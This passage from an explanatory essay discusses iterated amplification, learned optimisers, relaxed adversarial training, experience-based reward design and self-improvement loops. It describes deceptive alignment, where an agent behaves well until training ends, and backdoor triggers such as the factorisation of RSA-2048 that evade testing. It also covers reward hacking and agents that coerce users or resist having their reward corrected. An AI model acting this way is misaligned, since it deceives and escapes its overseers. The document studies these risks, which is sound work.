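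- If the imitation behaves exactly like Christiano with five IQ points fewer, and people know this for certain, it is very unlikely to put hidden transmitters in its programs.
- If the only guarantee is that people can't tell the imitation from the original, it could do anything that people can't detect.

Exact imitation is also very difficult. Yudkowsky points out that beating the nineteenth-century Go master Shusaku would be easier than imitating his play so well that no scholar could tell the difference. A human is much more intelligent than a pocket calculator, but needs pencil and paper to imitate one. An AI that could imitate a person perfectly would therefore probably be more intelligent than any human. Its developers would have a dangerous system before they could start using a method meant to make such systems safe.

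Christiano agrees that perfect imitation is implausible and says he doesn't rely on it. He wants imitations that may make many mistakes but contain no harmful optimisation, so that they can be much less intelligent than the person without being misaligned. He relies on informed oversight to detect a hidden Y, for example through a network that shares the agent's weights and explains the agent's reasoning to the overseer. He also needs a way to find the situations in which the agent would behave badly. If someone convinced him that either of these was impossible, he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed".

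### Imitations of imitations

After the first round, the loop copies a person working with imperfect copies, so any loss of intent affects the material for the next round. Yudkowsky writes D for the degree of imperfection that the method allows. A D-imitation is a copy of a person with that degree of imperfection, and a DD-imitation is what results from repeatedly copying teams of such copies. He says he would become interested in using the method if he believed four things:

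1. Developers can build AIs that learn both kinds of imitation before someone else's unaligned AI ends the world.
2. Both kinds reliably keep the goodness of the people they imitate.
3. Together, the imitations are powerful enough to remove the danger from other AI projects, and the alignment of the parts determines what the whole does.
4. Developers can either trust one powerful AI to imitate people faithfully, or obtain faithful imitations from many AIs that they mostly don't trust.

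Yudkowsky asks why developers who could trust a single AI with the task wouldn't use the same technique to align a powerful AI directly. For cases where they couldn't trust a single AI, he recalls a scheme that Christiano once described. Developers would train a million different predictors, hoping that at least one had no goal except to predict faithfully. Where the predictors disagreed, a real person would do the work, and developers would discard the predictors that had been wrong.

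Yudkowsky tried to estimate how many tests this would take. Suppose a team exchanges a quadrillion ($10^{15}$) messages, and a dishonest predictor wants to slip in false versions of about a billion ($10^9$) of them. It has to move about one millionth of its probability from true messages to false ones. Each test against a real person therefore multiplies its odds, relative to an honest predictor, by about $1 - 10^{-6}$. After $k$ tests its odds have fallen to

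$$(1-10^{-6})^k \approx e^{-k/10^6}$$

of what they were. Seven million tests reduce them by a factor of about 1,100. Among a million predictors, however, some could gain a thousandfold by making risky bets that happen to succeed, so he doubled the number to 14 million. At a day per test, this is about 38,000 years of human work.

Christiano guessed that a better procedure would need only a small, fixed number of tests for each bad predictor. But he had become pessimistic about using large collections of predictors, and he agreed that running a million of them for every task would take too much computation. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* introduces a more formal method of the same kind, which queries the demonstrator whenever plausible models disagree about the probabilities. The post gives a mathematical bound on how much a hidden optimiser could accomplish, but doesn't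 claim that eliminating such optimisers will be easy in practice. In later rounds of Christiano's loop, the demonstrator would be a team, so each query would take more work.

Christiano called the difficulties Yudkowsky raised legitimate and largely agreed with his account of them. But Yudkowsky thought that, taken together, they meant building an aligned superintelligence would require already having one, and Christiano saw no clear reason to believe they were that hard. Christiano also argued that most of them would affect rival approaches too. Yudkowsky still recommended giving Christiano as much money as he could use.

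### Networks with goals of their own

A network trained to imitate people could still have a purpose they don't share. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) describes how ordinary training could produce such a purpose. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally for options that score high on some objective it represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Training is an optimiser because it searches for good network weights. It may find a network that also conducts searches, which is called a learned optimiser or "mesa-optimizer".

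Programmers choose the training objective but not the objective of the learned optimiser, which can be anything that leads to good results on the training data. Suppose an agent gets a reward for reaching doors in a maze, and all the doors in training are red. An agent that looks for doors and an agent that looks for red things earn the same rewards. If the doors are later blue and the maze contains other red objects, the second agent will skilfully find its way to those objects instead of the doors.

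Distillation has the same weakness. It compares the network's answers with the amplified team's on the training questions, so it can't distinguish between goals that lead to the same answers there. Even if the overseer has good intentions, distillation can rule out an unintended goal only if that goal leads to a different answer on at least one training question.

Hubinger and colleagues give a simple mathematical reason why training might favour networks that search. They measure optimisation in bits, where one bit halves the set of remaining options. Training has $P$ bits to spend on an environment with $N$ kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy. Producing a network that can do $x$ bits of search by itself costs $f(x)$, and the rest goes into tuning fixed responses, divided among the $N$ situations. Each situation then receives

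$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x$$

bits in total. For example, let $P$ be 1,000 and let each bit of search cost 10 bits of training. With 5 kinds of situation, a network without search gets 200 bits in each, and a network with 50 bits of search gets only 150. With 100 kinds of situation, the network without search gets 10 bits and the one with search gets 55. The more varied the environment, the more search pays off. The model leaves out a lot, including the fact that real situations resemble each other, which makes fixed responses more useful than it assumes.

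Imitating people may also push a network toward goals of its own. People often pursue goals, so predicting them well may require something like their reasoning and motives, which the network could then reuse. Training may also find simple stand-ins for the intended goal first. For example, a child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later, whereas caring directly about pain takes much less thought.

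More training doesn't necessarily correct the goal. In one example, an agent runs through the same small grid five times. Training rewards it for going to corner A, but its own goal is to reach corner B as often as possible. Training can change the agent after each of the first two runs, but not after that. If the agent goes to B in the first run, training gives it the goal of reaching A, and it gets to B only once. If it goes to A in the first two runs, it keeps its goal and can go to B in the other three. An agent that understands this will do what training rewards until training ends. Hubinger and colleagues call this *deceptive alignment*.

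This kind of deception requires the agent to have goals that extend beyond the next update to its weights, to have some idea of what training is selecting for, and to expect the threat of modification to end. A network whose only goal is to give the best answer to the current question has no such reason to deceive. In Christiano's loop, a deceptive network would be especially harmful because copies of it help the person check its successor.

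In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues believed that existing systems didn't contain dangerous learned optimisers and said it was unknown whether future ones would. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* observes that most of the work on the problem has been informal or semi-formal. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that advanced imitation learners probably wouldn't cause human extinction. They reply to six arguments to the contrary, including the one about deceptive alignment, and note that most of the six depend on a story about a subroutine inside the imitator. Their conclusion concerns systems that imitate humans, so it applies most directly to the first round of the loop, before the network begins to imitate people working with networks.

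### What testing would have to achieve

Adversarial training can remove a wrong goal only if it includes a situation where that goal and the intended one lead to different behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues point out that it needs such a situation for every wrong goal that training would find more easily than the intended one. If shorter goals are easier to find, with length measured in bits, then about a million possible goals would be easier to find than a 20-bit intended goal, and about a billion would be easier to find than a 30-bit one. One situation can rule out many wrong goals at once, but there are still very many to rule out when the intended goal is complicated.

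Christiano describes a related difficulty with testing. Suppose finding the $N$th way a network can fail takes $2^N$ seconds. The 25th would take about a year and the 35th about a thousand years. Once the network is in use, it is likely to fail in ways its testers never found.

Even a very long series of successful tests gives limited assurance. Hubinger works through a simple case in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*. Suppose a network has a fixed but unknown chance of misbehaving each time it acts, and all chances are equally likely beforehand. If it has behaved well $n$ times in training, the probability that it misbehaves at least once in the next $m$ uses is

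$$\frac{m}{n+m+1}$$

After a million successes and no failures, the estimated chance of at least one failure is about 1% over the next 10,000 uses and 50% over the next million. This calculation assumes that the network behaves the same way in training and in use, but a deceptive network would try to behave differently.

Such a network could wait for a signal that its testers can't produce. Christiano's example is the factorisation of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit product of two primes. Nobody had found the factors when Hubinger wrote, but anyone who saw them could check them by multiplication. A network that misbehaves only after seeing the correct factors would pass every test, and someone might well publish the factors later. The network could also use a simpler signal, such as the date.

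In *relaxed* adversarial training, the adversary describes an input instead of producing it, for example "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". An amplified overseer then estimates how likely such an input is to occur in use and how likely the network is to misbehave on it. Training penalises the network according to the combined probability. For this to work, the adversary must find a description of any serious failure, and the overseer must correctly judge how the network would behave on inputs that nobody can produce.

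The overseer therefore has to understand what happens inside the network, which is the purpose of transparency tools. Christiano suggests this is possible because a disastrous failure would need the network's intelligence, and only the parts of a network that do something during training become intelligent. Some trace of the failure's trigger should therefore be visible while the network works on ordinary training data, even if that data never includes the trigger.

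But Gillen's worry about training against visible faults applies here too, since failures that people can't understand could remain. For this reason, if a potentially catastrophic failure were found, Christiano would treat it as a near miss and seriously rework the project, unless he had great confidence in the tools.

The overseer itself may not be trustworthy, since it includes copies of the network it inspects. Hubinger proposes keeping an older version that people trust and using it to inspect the newer ones. If the latest version is bad, the overseer can run a binary search through the saved versions to find where the problem began, and developers would then retrain from just before that point. This works only if the problem doesn't become undetectable between two inspections.

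Practical results so far fall well short of these requirements. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, researchers trained a classifier to filter out text in which someone gets injured, and people searched for its mistakes using a special tool. Training on those mistakes roughly doubled the time people took to find new ones, which is an improvement but far from a guarantee. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) notes that even superhuman programs such as AlphaZero are highly vulnerable to adversarial attack, so high average ability evidently doesn't ensure good behaviour in the worst case.

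### Which version of the loop?

The danger also depends on how the network learns from the amplified team. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) compares five variants on whether the training objective is good, whether the network would adopt it, how expensive the training is, and how useful the result would be.

| What the network learns to do | Effect on hidden goals | Cost and usefulness |
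|---|---|---|
| Imitate the team, with occasional inspections | Inspectors must catch deception soon after it begins | Useful if people can divide hard tasks; inspections may never pass |
| Imitate the team and satisfy it at every step that the network is safe | May prevent deception, or teach the network to pass inspection | Needs more oversight, but trains the network to meet the standard |
| Win the team's approval, with the same safety training | Gives the network a reason to fool the person | May produce better ideas than people have, or merely convincing ones |
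| Imitate the team and help it earn an outside reward | May encourage clear explanations or tricks | Gives a richer training signal and suits long-term tasks |
| Imitate the team and help it predict a separate, reward-trained agent | The separate agent could do harm before developers discard it | Allows powerful reward training, but requires two models |

With perfect training, pure imitation leads to HCH, which consists only of people. Training on approval generally leads instead to a system in which people alternate with networks that try to please them, and Hubinger thinks a guarantee for such a system would be very hard to obtain. This is a problem for Christiano, who expected to need approval rewards in many important applications.

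Hubinger suggests that overseers could look for a property that rules out deception and is easier to check for than deception. His candidate is *myopia*. A myopic network chooses an answer by a fixed standard, such as how close it is to HCH's answer, and ignores the consequences of giving it. Imitation and approval for single answers are both compatible with myopia. An outside reward for long-term results pushes the network away from myopia, so the variant best suited to long projects is also harder to check.

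### The cost of keeping intent

An aligned agent helps little if careless developers can build a stronger one much sooner. Yudkowsky would accept a method that needed about twenty times as much computation as competing methods, but Christiano called even a tenfold slowdown "almost totally doomed".

The pessimistic commenter on *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* estimated development time instead. The commenter gave a 10% chance that an aligned version would take at most five times as long to build as an unrestricted one, and a 30% chance that it would take at most ten times as long, leaving a 70% chance that it would take even longer or never succeed. If the unrestricted version took ten years, Yudkowsky's extra two years would make the aligned version take 1.2 times as long. The commenter gave only a 3% chance of a delay that small.

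These estimates assume a budget of $10 million a year and an otherwise unchanging world. They also apply to a narrow version of the method, in which every distillation step uses only supervised learning and whatever makes it safe. The commenter said that a broader version, which used every available tool and resource to build the next system, might be more promising. In the same discussion, Christiano put the chance that "we'd be fine without any kind of coordination" at about 50%. Another participant pointed out that it was unclear which risks this covered and what counted as fine.

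The commenter still thought amplification might be the most promising approach, but expected it to need help from governments, perhaps including limits on who can buy large amounts of computing power. The other participant doubted that research would show in time whether such measures were necessary. If work on a safe method made little progress, people could blame the method, the researchers or the fact that it was still early, and those who started out optimistic would probably stay optimistic until it was too late.

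## The case that only an outside signal makes an agent powerful

The network in Yudkowsky's Go example stops improving because it gets no outside signal about which moves win. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, think language models face a similar limit. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that agents will surpass people mainly by acting in the world and learning from what happens.

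### Learning from consequences

Developers usually train a language model to imitate human text and then reward it for answers that people rate highly. Silver and Sutton doubt that imitation alone can produce superhuman intelligence in many important subjects, because new theorems and technologies lie outside existing human data. Ratings don't remove this limit if experts judge actions without seeing their consequences, which Silver and Sutton call "human prejudgement". An agent trained this way can't discover a strategy that its raters underestimate, because they rate it poorly whenever the agent tries it.

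The alternative is a *grounded* reward, a signal that comes from the agent's environment. People can be part of that environment. An expert who reads a cake recipe and a user who eats the cake both give human feedback, but only the user reports a consequence of following the recipe. A health assistant could learn from its user's resting heart rate, and a system that designs materials could learn from their measured strength.

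Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that writes mathematical proofs in a formal language so another program can check every step. It began with about a hundred thousand proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by interacting with the proof checker. It was the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

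"Welcome to the Era of Experience" gives the example of an agent trained on human reasoning from earlier periods. With data from 5,000 years ago, it might explain a physical problem in terms of spirits, and with data from 300 years ago, in terms of Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each way of thinking by running experiments. The paper argues that an agent that can't do the same would become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

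This argument is directly relevant to Christiano's loop, because the loop's ideal limit, HCH, is an enormous group of people consulting each other, and no amount of consultation will reveal whether an untested drug works. But the ceiling that Silver and Sutton describe applies to a rater whose ability stays the same, while Christiano's overseer gets more capable every round. A large team with plenty of time might see the merit of a strategy that a single expert would reject.

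People in the loop could also read the results of experiments without making any measurement the agent's goal. Christiano and colleagues' permutation task already worked a little like this, since the stand-in for the person could look up correct facts. So an agent may need outside information to become powerful, but not an outside *reward*. The case against Christiano's loop is strongest in subjects where knowledge comes from experiments that the loop can't access.

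Silver has since left DeepMind to pursue his view at his own company, Ineffable Intelligence. The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence* quotes his goal as an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin, two of the company's investors, describe the plan as "No pre-training. No imitation." That goes further than the 2025 essay, which proposed building on existing technology and gave as its example a program that started from human proofs. The company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation, according to Kahn's (2026) *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders,’ hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*. These figures reflect investors' confidence in the plan, but whether an agent can become generally capable without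 any human data remains an open question.

### Who decides which consequences count?

The world offers countless signals, including profit, exam results, energy use and pain. An agent that maximises just one of them would not make a good general assistant, so Silver and Sutton propose to let users shape the reward. A neural network would take in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment, and return a single number as the reward. In a simple version, this number is a weighted sum of measurements:

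$$r = w_1s_1 + w_2s_2 + \dots + w_ns_n$$

If a user asks to get fitter, the network might give weight to heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The agent then learns by trial and error to increase $r$, while the network adjusts the weights $w$ based on how satisfied the user reports being. With these two levels of optimisation, a small amount of human feedback could direct a large amount of learning.

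This brings back the problem that Christiano's proposal was meant to avoid, because someone again has to specify a reward that tracks what people care about. Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, gives examples of how this could go wrong. An agent rewarded for steps on a fitness tracker could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. One rewarded for the user's actual exercise could force the user to exercise and prevent them from switching it off. An agent with five years to improve someone's Spanish exam results might bribe the examiner, or gather money and power because both could be useful.

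Adding the user's satisfaction to the reward doesn't solve this, because the agent could also get good feedback by coercing or manipulating the user. Byrnes imagines a scheme with a hundred adjustable weights and argues that a clever method of choosing the weights doesn't help if every setting leads a sufficiently capable agent to do something terrible.

Silver and Sutton answer that people can correct a bad reward as they go. If an agent told to make paperclips causes concern, its reward can change long before it uses up the Earth's resources. People already do this with each other when they set a target, see someone gaming it, and change the target. The essay adds that experiments in the physical world take time, which may slow the agent's self-improvement. It admits that perfect alignment isn't guaranteed, that agents acting alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene,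 and that agents which don't think in human terms may be harder to understand. In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver says that he doesn't claim to have the answers and that making such a system safe needs an enormous amount of research.

Trial and error works well today for fixing a flawed reward. When a boat in a video game collected points by spinning in circles instead of racing, its programmers could change the reward and start again. Byrnes expects this to stop working once agents plan well enough to foresee the correction. As in deceptive alignment, an agent that wants to keep its current goal might then behave well until nobody could stop it. Until then, the corrections would seem to work, so developers would get little warning.

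The disagreement is mostly about whether the agent would let people change its reward. Silver and Sutton don't explain why it would, which is a serious gap in their safety argument. Byrnes overstates the opposing case when he says people could be "all-but-certain" that such an agent was only pretending to be kind. That claim depends on his broader theory of how these agents form motives, and nobody has tested it on the kind of agent he describes. He agrees with the essay about capability, however, and expects powerful AI to learn mostly from experience, which he sees as a reason for alarm.

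### When a model can improve by checking itself

A loop without an outside signal must get its information about quality from the model itself. The loop can still improve the model if the model is better at recognising good answers than at producing them. For example, a student who can't solve an equation may still be able to check a proposed solution by substituting it into the equation.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turn this idea into a measurement. A model $f$ writes many answers, a checker $g$ scores them, and a filter keeps those that score well. Let $J(f)$ be the average true quality of the model's answers, and $J(f_g)$ the average quality of those that remain. The *generation-verification gap* is the difference:

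$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J(f_g) - J(f)$$

In self-improvement, a model writes answers and checks them itself, and the next model learns to imitate the ones that passed. If the passing answers are better on average than all the answers the first model wrote, the next model improves by at least that gap, minus any quality lost in imitation. In the terms used for AlphaGo Zero, filtering is the improvement operator and imitation is distillation.

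Suppose 40% of a model's answers are right, and the checker passes 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, 32 right and 24 wrong ones pass, so 57% of the kept answers are right, a gap of 17 percentage points over the model's original 40%. If the next model reproduces the kept answers perfectly, filtering its answers with the same checker raises the share of right answers to 73%.

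The general rule is easier to see with odds. If $p$ is the share of right answers before filtering and $p'$ the share afterwards, then

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{\text{pass rate of right answers}}{\text{pass rate of wrong answers}}$$

Here the last fraction is 80/40, so each round doubles the odds of a right answer, from 2:3 to 4:3 and then to 8:3. If the checker instead passes 90% of the wrong answers, the fraction is 80/90. The loop then makes the model worse, lowering the share of right answers from 40% to 37% in one round, even though the checker still rejects some wrong answers.

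With the better checker, the same rule predicts 96% after five rounds. This assumes that the copying is perfect, the questions are equally difficult, and the checker's error rates stay the same. The last assumption is the least realistic, because the wrong answers that survive one round are the ones the checker tends to pass. If the checker always gave the same result for the same answer, the second round would pass everything the first had passed, and the share would stay at 57%.

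A perfect outside check would pass every right answer and no wrong ones, so one round would be enough in this example. But it couldn't help with a question the model never answers correctly, because there would be no right answer to keep.

### How large the gap is in practice

Song and colleagues measured the gap in several families of open language models, mainly on school and competition mathematics. They took 128 answers to each question and asked a model to judge each answer once. They used the correct solutions only to measure the results.

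The smallest models could barely improve themselves. Some got a fair number of answers right, but filtering by their own verdicts usually left accuracy unchanged or lowered it. Larger models did better. To compare models of different strength, Song and colleagues divided the gap by the improvement still available. In the example above, the model could gain at most 60 points and gained 17, so this *relative gap* is about 29%. With some checking methods, such as asking for a written justification and a score, the relative gap rose steadily with the computation used in the model's original training.

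The gap also depends on how well the model checks answers relative to how well it writes them. It grew when a stronger model checked the same writer's answers, and shrank when a stronger model wrote answers for the same checker, because the stronger writer's mistakes were harder to detect. The loop therefore slows down if the model gets better at writing answers but not at checking them.

The gain from filtering differed greatly between tasks. On small sudoku puzzles, a model with 72 billion parameters (adjustable weights) was right 9% of the time, and filtering raised this to 26%. Models with 7 billion parameters or fewer gained essentially nothing, although checking a sudoku is much easier than solving it. On trivia questions, filtering added less than one percentage point for every model, including one that answered 41% of them correctly. Song and colleagues suggest that a model that hasn't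 learned a fact can't recognise it either.

More recent work shows that this explanation is too simple. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight open models invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, and tested them throughout training. The models learned to confirm a fact before they could produce it. With enough training, they could usually do both reliably, which closed the gap. A model can therefore have a gap on facts it has half learned and none on facts it knows well or has never seen.

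Davidson and colleagues also replaced some facts with new versions. The models soon gave the new answers to open questions, but when asked to check answers, they accepted both the old and new ones. A loop that relied on such a checker could fail to remove outdated answers.

They distinguish this factual gap from a *computational* gap, as in sudoku, and an *aesthetic* gap, as when someone recognises great prose but can't write it. Christiano's loop would often depend on judgements closer to the aesthetic kind, such as whether a transit plan treats a small group fairly. Researchers can't easily measure whether the checker is right in these cases, so the good results in mathematics are weak evidence about them.

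### Why the improvement stops

Song and colleagues then repeated the cycle of filtering and imitation on school mathematics, with models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. Larger models started from a higher level but stopped improving about as quickly as smaller ones. When the checker labelled answers correct or incorrect without a written justification, the gap nearly vanished after one round.

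Part of the apparent progress came from learning the answer format that the test required, rather than from better reasoning. This is why, after the first round, two of the models scored higher than the filtered answers they had learned from. The gap leaves out this effect, which is one reason to measure the gap separately from the change in test scores.

The models also produced a narrower range of answers, becoming more likely to be right on the first attempt but less likely to be right at least once in many attempts. For example, suppose a model answers a difficult question correctly 10% of the time, and the checker favors a common mistake, so it passes 80% of wrong answers but only 40% of correct ones. The share of correct answers falls to 5% after one round and 3% after two. The chance of at least one correct answer in 16 attempts falls from 81% to 58% and then to 35%. Gains on easier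 questions can hide this decline in the average score, even as the model loses the rare answers from which it could have learned something new.

This is good evidence that simple filtering loops stall without new information, but it doesn't prove that every loop without an outside signal must stall. In the experiments, each checker assessed answers alone and without extra help, whereas in Christiano's loop the team would divide the question, consult several copies and check the parts separately. Some results suggest that better checking would help. Keeping only answers that passed two different kinds of check gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model a gap of 7.7 points, compared with 5.3 and 2.8 for either check alone. The experiments don't show whether amplification can keep producing such improvements round after round, which is the more important question.

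### Loops compared by their source of feedback

Human demonstrations can guide a loop without anyone scoring the model's answers. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) developed such a method, SPIN, in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*. The model answers questions that already have human-approved answers. Training then makes the next model favour the approved answers over its predecessor's, and the process repeats with answers from the new model.

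SPIN stops changing a model once the model's answers have the same distribution as the demonstrators' answers in the data. Suppose the demonstrators answer a question with A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, while the model gives each answer half the time. Training raises the model's share of A to 70%, and it stays there because the two sets of answers can no longer be told apart. If B is a mistake, the finished model still makes it 30% of the time. In the experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on a group of standard tests rose from 58.1 to 63.2 over four rounds, with nearly all of the gain in the first three. SPIN and AlphaGo Zero both use a form of self-play, but only SPIN is limited to the level of its demonstrators.

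Once the human demonstrations are removed, the model has only its own judgments to learn from. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues first trained a 70-billion-parameter model on a small set of human examples, including examples of how to grade answers. The model then wrote several answers to each new question, graded them, and learned to prefer the best to the worst. An automated judge preferred its answers to those of GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model at the time, in 9.9% of comparisons before two rounds of this self-grading and 20.4% afterwards. The model also got somewhat better at grading. But its answers became much longer, and automated judges often favour longer answers, so the win rate probably overstates the improvement.

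A majority vote is a simpler kind of self-check. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a model answer each mathematics problem many times and rewarded the answers that matched the most common one. A model specialised in mathematics improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on a well-known competition without being shown any correct solutions. This works when the model's mistakes are spread across many different answers. If a model is right 40% of the time and gives six wrong answers 10% of the time each, the vote will nearly always pick the right one. But if a single wrong answer comes up 50% of the time, training reinforces that mistake.

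The vote also rewards agreement whether or not the answer is correct, and a model can agree with itself perfectly by giving the same answer to every question. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) observed this kind of collapse in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* At first, training on majority votes did about as well as training on correct solutions. With longer training, the votes kept getting more unanimous while accuracy suddenly collapsed. Because both kinds of training started from the same point, this comparison tests the effect of the outside signal more clearly than one between separate projects.

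Two methods from 2025 let the model invent its own problems as well. *R-Zero*, by Huang, Yu and colleagues, uses two copies of a model. One earns rewards for writing problems that the other answers inconsistently, and the other learns to solve them. A majority vote among the second copy's answers determines which solution counts as correct, so this loop has no outside check either. Three rounds raised the mathematics score of a 4-billion-parameter model by 6.5 points. But as the problems became harder, the share of majority votes that were correct fell from 79% to 63%, so the model was training on more wrong answers.

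*Absolute Zero*, by Zhao, Wu and colleagues, trains a model on problems it sets itself about short computer programs, and runs the programs to check the answers. The model may have to predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several examples. It gets the highest reward for setting problems that it can solve only rarely. A 7-billion-parameter model specialised in code gained 10.2 points on average across programming and mathematics tests, although it had practised only on programs. Running the programs remains a correct check as the problems get harder, which removes the weakness that appeared in *R-Zero*.

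| Source of feedback | Reported gain | How long it lasted | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrations (SPIN) | 58.1 to 63.2 on standard tests | Four rounds, the last adding very little | The model's answers become indistinguishable from the data |
| The model's own grades (self-rewarding models) | 9.9% to 20.4% preferred over GPT-4 Turbo | Still rising after two rounds | The model's ability to judge, and the judges' liking for long answers |
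| The model's own verdicts (Song and colleagues) | Up to 17 points in one round, on sudoku | Two or three rounds, in mathematics | The checker keeps passing the same mistakes, and rare right answers disappear |
| Majority vote (*TTRL*) | 12.9% to 40.2% on competition problems | Longer training with such votes can end in collapse | Agreement replaces correctness |
| Majority vote on invented problems (*R-Zero*) | 6.5 points in mathematics | Three rounds | The votes become less accurate as problems get harder |
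| Running code (*Absolute Zero*) | 10.2 points across programming and mathematics | Continuous training, without separate rounds | The problems must be ones that a program can check |

The gains in the table come from different models and tests, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The causes of failure are more informative. Demonstrations lead the model towards a fixed level of performance, and self-checks become less useful as the model learns to satisfy them. Checking answers by running code has neither weakness, but it only works for precise questions.

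Even reliable outside feedback may not teach a model as much as the model's scores suggest. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared models before and after training on problems with checkable answers. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models solved more problems when given hundreds of attempts. The training seems to have made the models more reliable at things they could already do occasionally, while somewhat reducing their variety. This weakens the claim that an outside signal is enough to produce new abilities, at least with the methods and amounts of training in that study. AlphaGo Zero did go far beyond its starting point, but it also had tree search to find moves that its network would rarely have played.

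### Tree search in language models

The obvious next step is to give language models the same kind of search. The Chinese company DeepSeek tried this while developing its reasoning model R1 and reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that it failed. A Go player has at most 362 options per turn, including passing. A language model chooses each word or word fragment from a vocabulary that can exceed 100,000, and a long solution contains thousands of such choices. DeepSeek limited how far the search could branch at each point, but the model then tended to get stuck on mediocre solutions.

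DeepSeek also found it hard to train a value function that could evaluate half-finished reasoning, whereas in Go the results of finished games keep correcting the value function. Search could improve a model's answers if a good value function already existed, but DeepSeek couldn't get repeated rounds of search and training to keep improving the model.

A simpler method worked much better. DeepSeek let the model write complete solutions, checked the final answers, and reinforced the reasoning that had led to correct ones. Trained this way without human examples of reasoning, a version called R1-Zero went from 15.6% to more than 70% on competition mathematics. The outside signal was evidently enough for a large improvement without any tree search. Writing a long chain of reasoning may partly replace tree search, since the model can try an approach, detect a problem and go back.

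Tree search has succeeded where researchers made the steps larger and easier to check. In *rStar-Math* (2025), Guan, Zhang and colleagues had small models write each step of a solution both in words and as code, and discarded steps whose code didn't run. The search then estimated how often each step led to the correct final answer. The models learned from the best solutions, and a second network learned to score good steps above bad ones. After four rounds, a 7-billion-parameter model that used search while answering had raised its score from 58.8% to 90.0% on a standard set of mathematics problems. AlphaProof goes further, since its proof checker can reject any invalid step.

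These successes resemble AlphaGo Zero much more than Christiano's proposal, because known answers or a proof checker determine what counts as success. They show that the loop can work in a much larger space of possibilities than Go's. Replacing these checks with a person's judgement remains a separate problem.

### Where the three views part

Silver and Sutton, Christiano and Yudkowsky all accept that a loop can make a policy stronger. They disagree about what policy it produces when no outside result corrects it. Christiano hopes for something close to the judgement a person would reach after very long reflection. Yudkowsky thinks the loop may settle on an answer that nothing has checked. If the echo-chamber argument is right, the loop would only rearrange what people already know. One question is therefore whether the loop settles on a policy at all and, if so, which one.

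An outside score may not determine a single policy either. This is harmless in Go, but when an agent works with people, many ways of acting may be equally successful, and self-play could arrive at one that nobody would want or expect.

Christiano's proposal also depends on people being able to divide hard work into steps that they can judge. If they can't, the loop has nothing to guide it, and developers will have a strong reason to use measurable rewards instead. Even if they can, thinking longer may change an agent's intent, because a search can exploit flaws in the standard that guides it. Copying each improved policy into a network could also fail to preserve that intent, since the network could learn the right answers without learning to want what its overseers want.

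## Does the loop settle, and on what policy?

Mathematicians have worked out when repeated improvement reaches the best policy in loops with a reward, and how much worse errors can make the resulting policy. Few of these results apply directly to Christiano's loop, which has no reward. But they show which features keep a loop stable, so we can ask whether amplification has similar features.

### Exact improvement

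Suppose an agent receives a reward at every step, and a reward $k$ steps away counts $\gamma^k$ as much as an immediate one, where the *discount factor* $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. The value $V_\pi(s)$ of a policy $\pi$ in situation $s$ is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from following $\pi$. $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the total it can expect from taking action $a$ first and following $\pi$ afterwards.

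The *policy improvement theorem* concerns a new policy $\pi'$ that never makes a choice worse than the old policy's average:

$$\text{if } Q_\pi(s,\pi'(s)) \ge V_\pi(s) \text{ for every } s, \text{ then } V_{\pi'}(s) \ge V_\pi(s) \text{ for every } s$$

By assumption, following $\pi'$ for one step and $\pi$ afterwards is at least as good as following $\pi$ throughout. The same is true from whatever situation comes next, so following $\pi'$ for two steps is at least as good as following it for one. Repeating the argument shows that following $\pi'$ forever is at least as good as following $\pi$. *CertRL* (2020) contains a computer-checked version of this proof.

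*Policy iteration* applies the theorem repeatedly. Each round computes the exact value of the current policy, then switches to the action with the highest $Q$ in every situation. Suppose an agent in town A can stay and earn 1 per step, or take one step to move to town B, earning nothing that step and 2 per step afterward. With $\gamma = 0.9$, always staying is worth 10 and being in B is worth 20. Moving is therefore worth $0.9 \times 20 = 18$, so the agent switches to moving. In the next round, staying one more step before moving would be worth $1 + 0.9 \times 18 = 17.2$, which is less than 18, so the policy stops changing.

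With finitely many situations and actions, there are finitely many policies. Each round raises the value of at least one situation and lowers none, so the loop never returns to an earlier policy and must eventually stop. When it stops, no single change of action helps, and by the reasoning behind the theorem, no combination of changes helps either. Policy iteration therefore finds an exactly optimal policy in a finite number of steps from any starting policy, as the textbook *Dynamic Programming* (2024) states.

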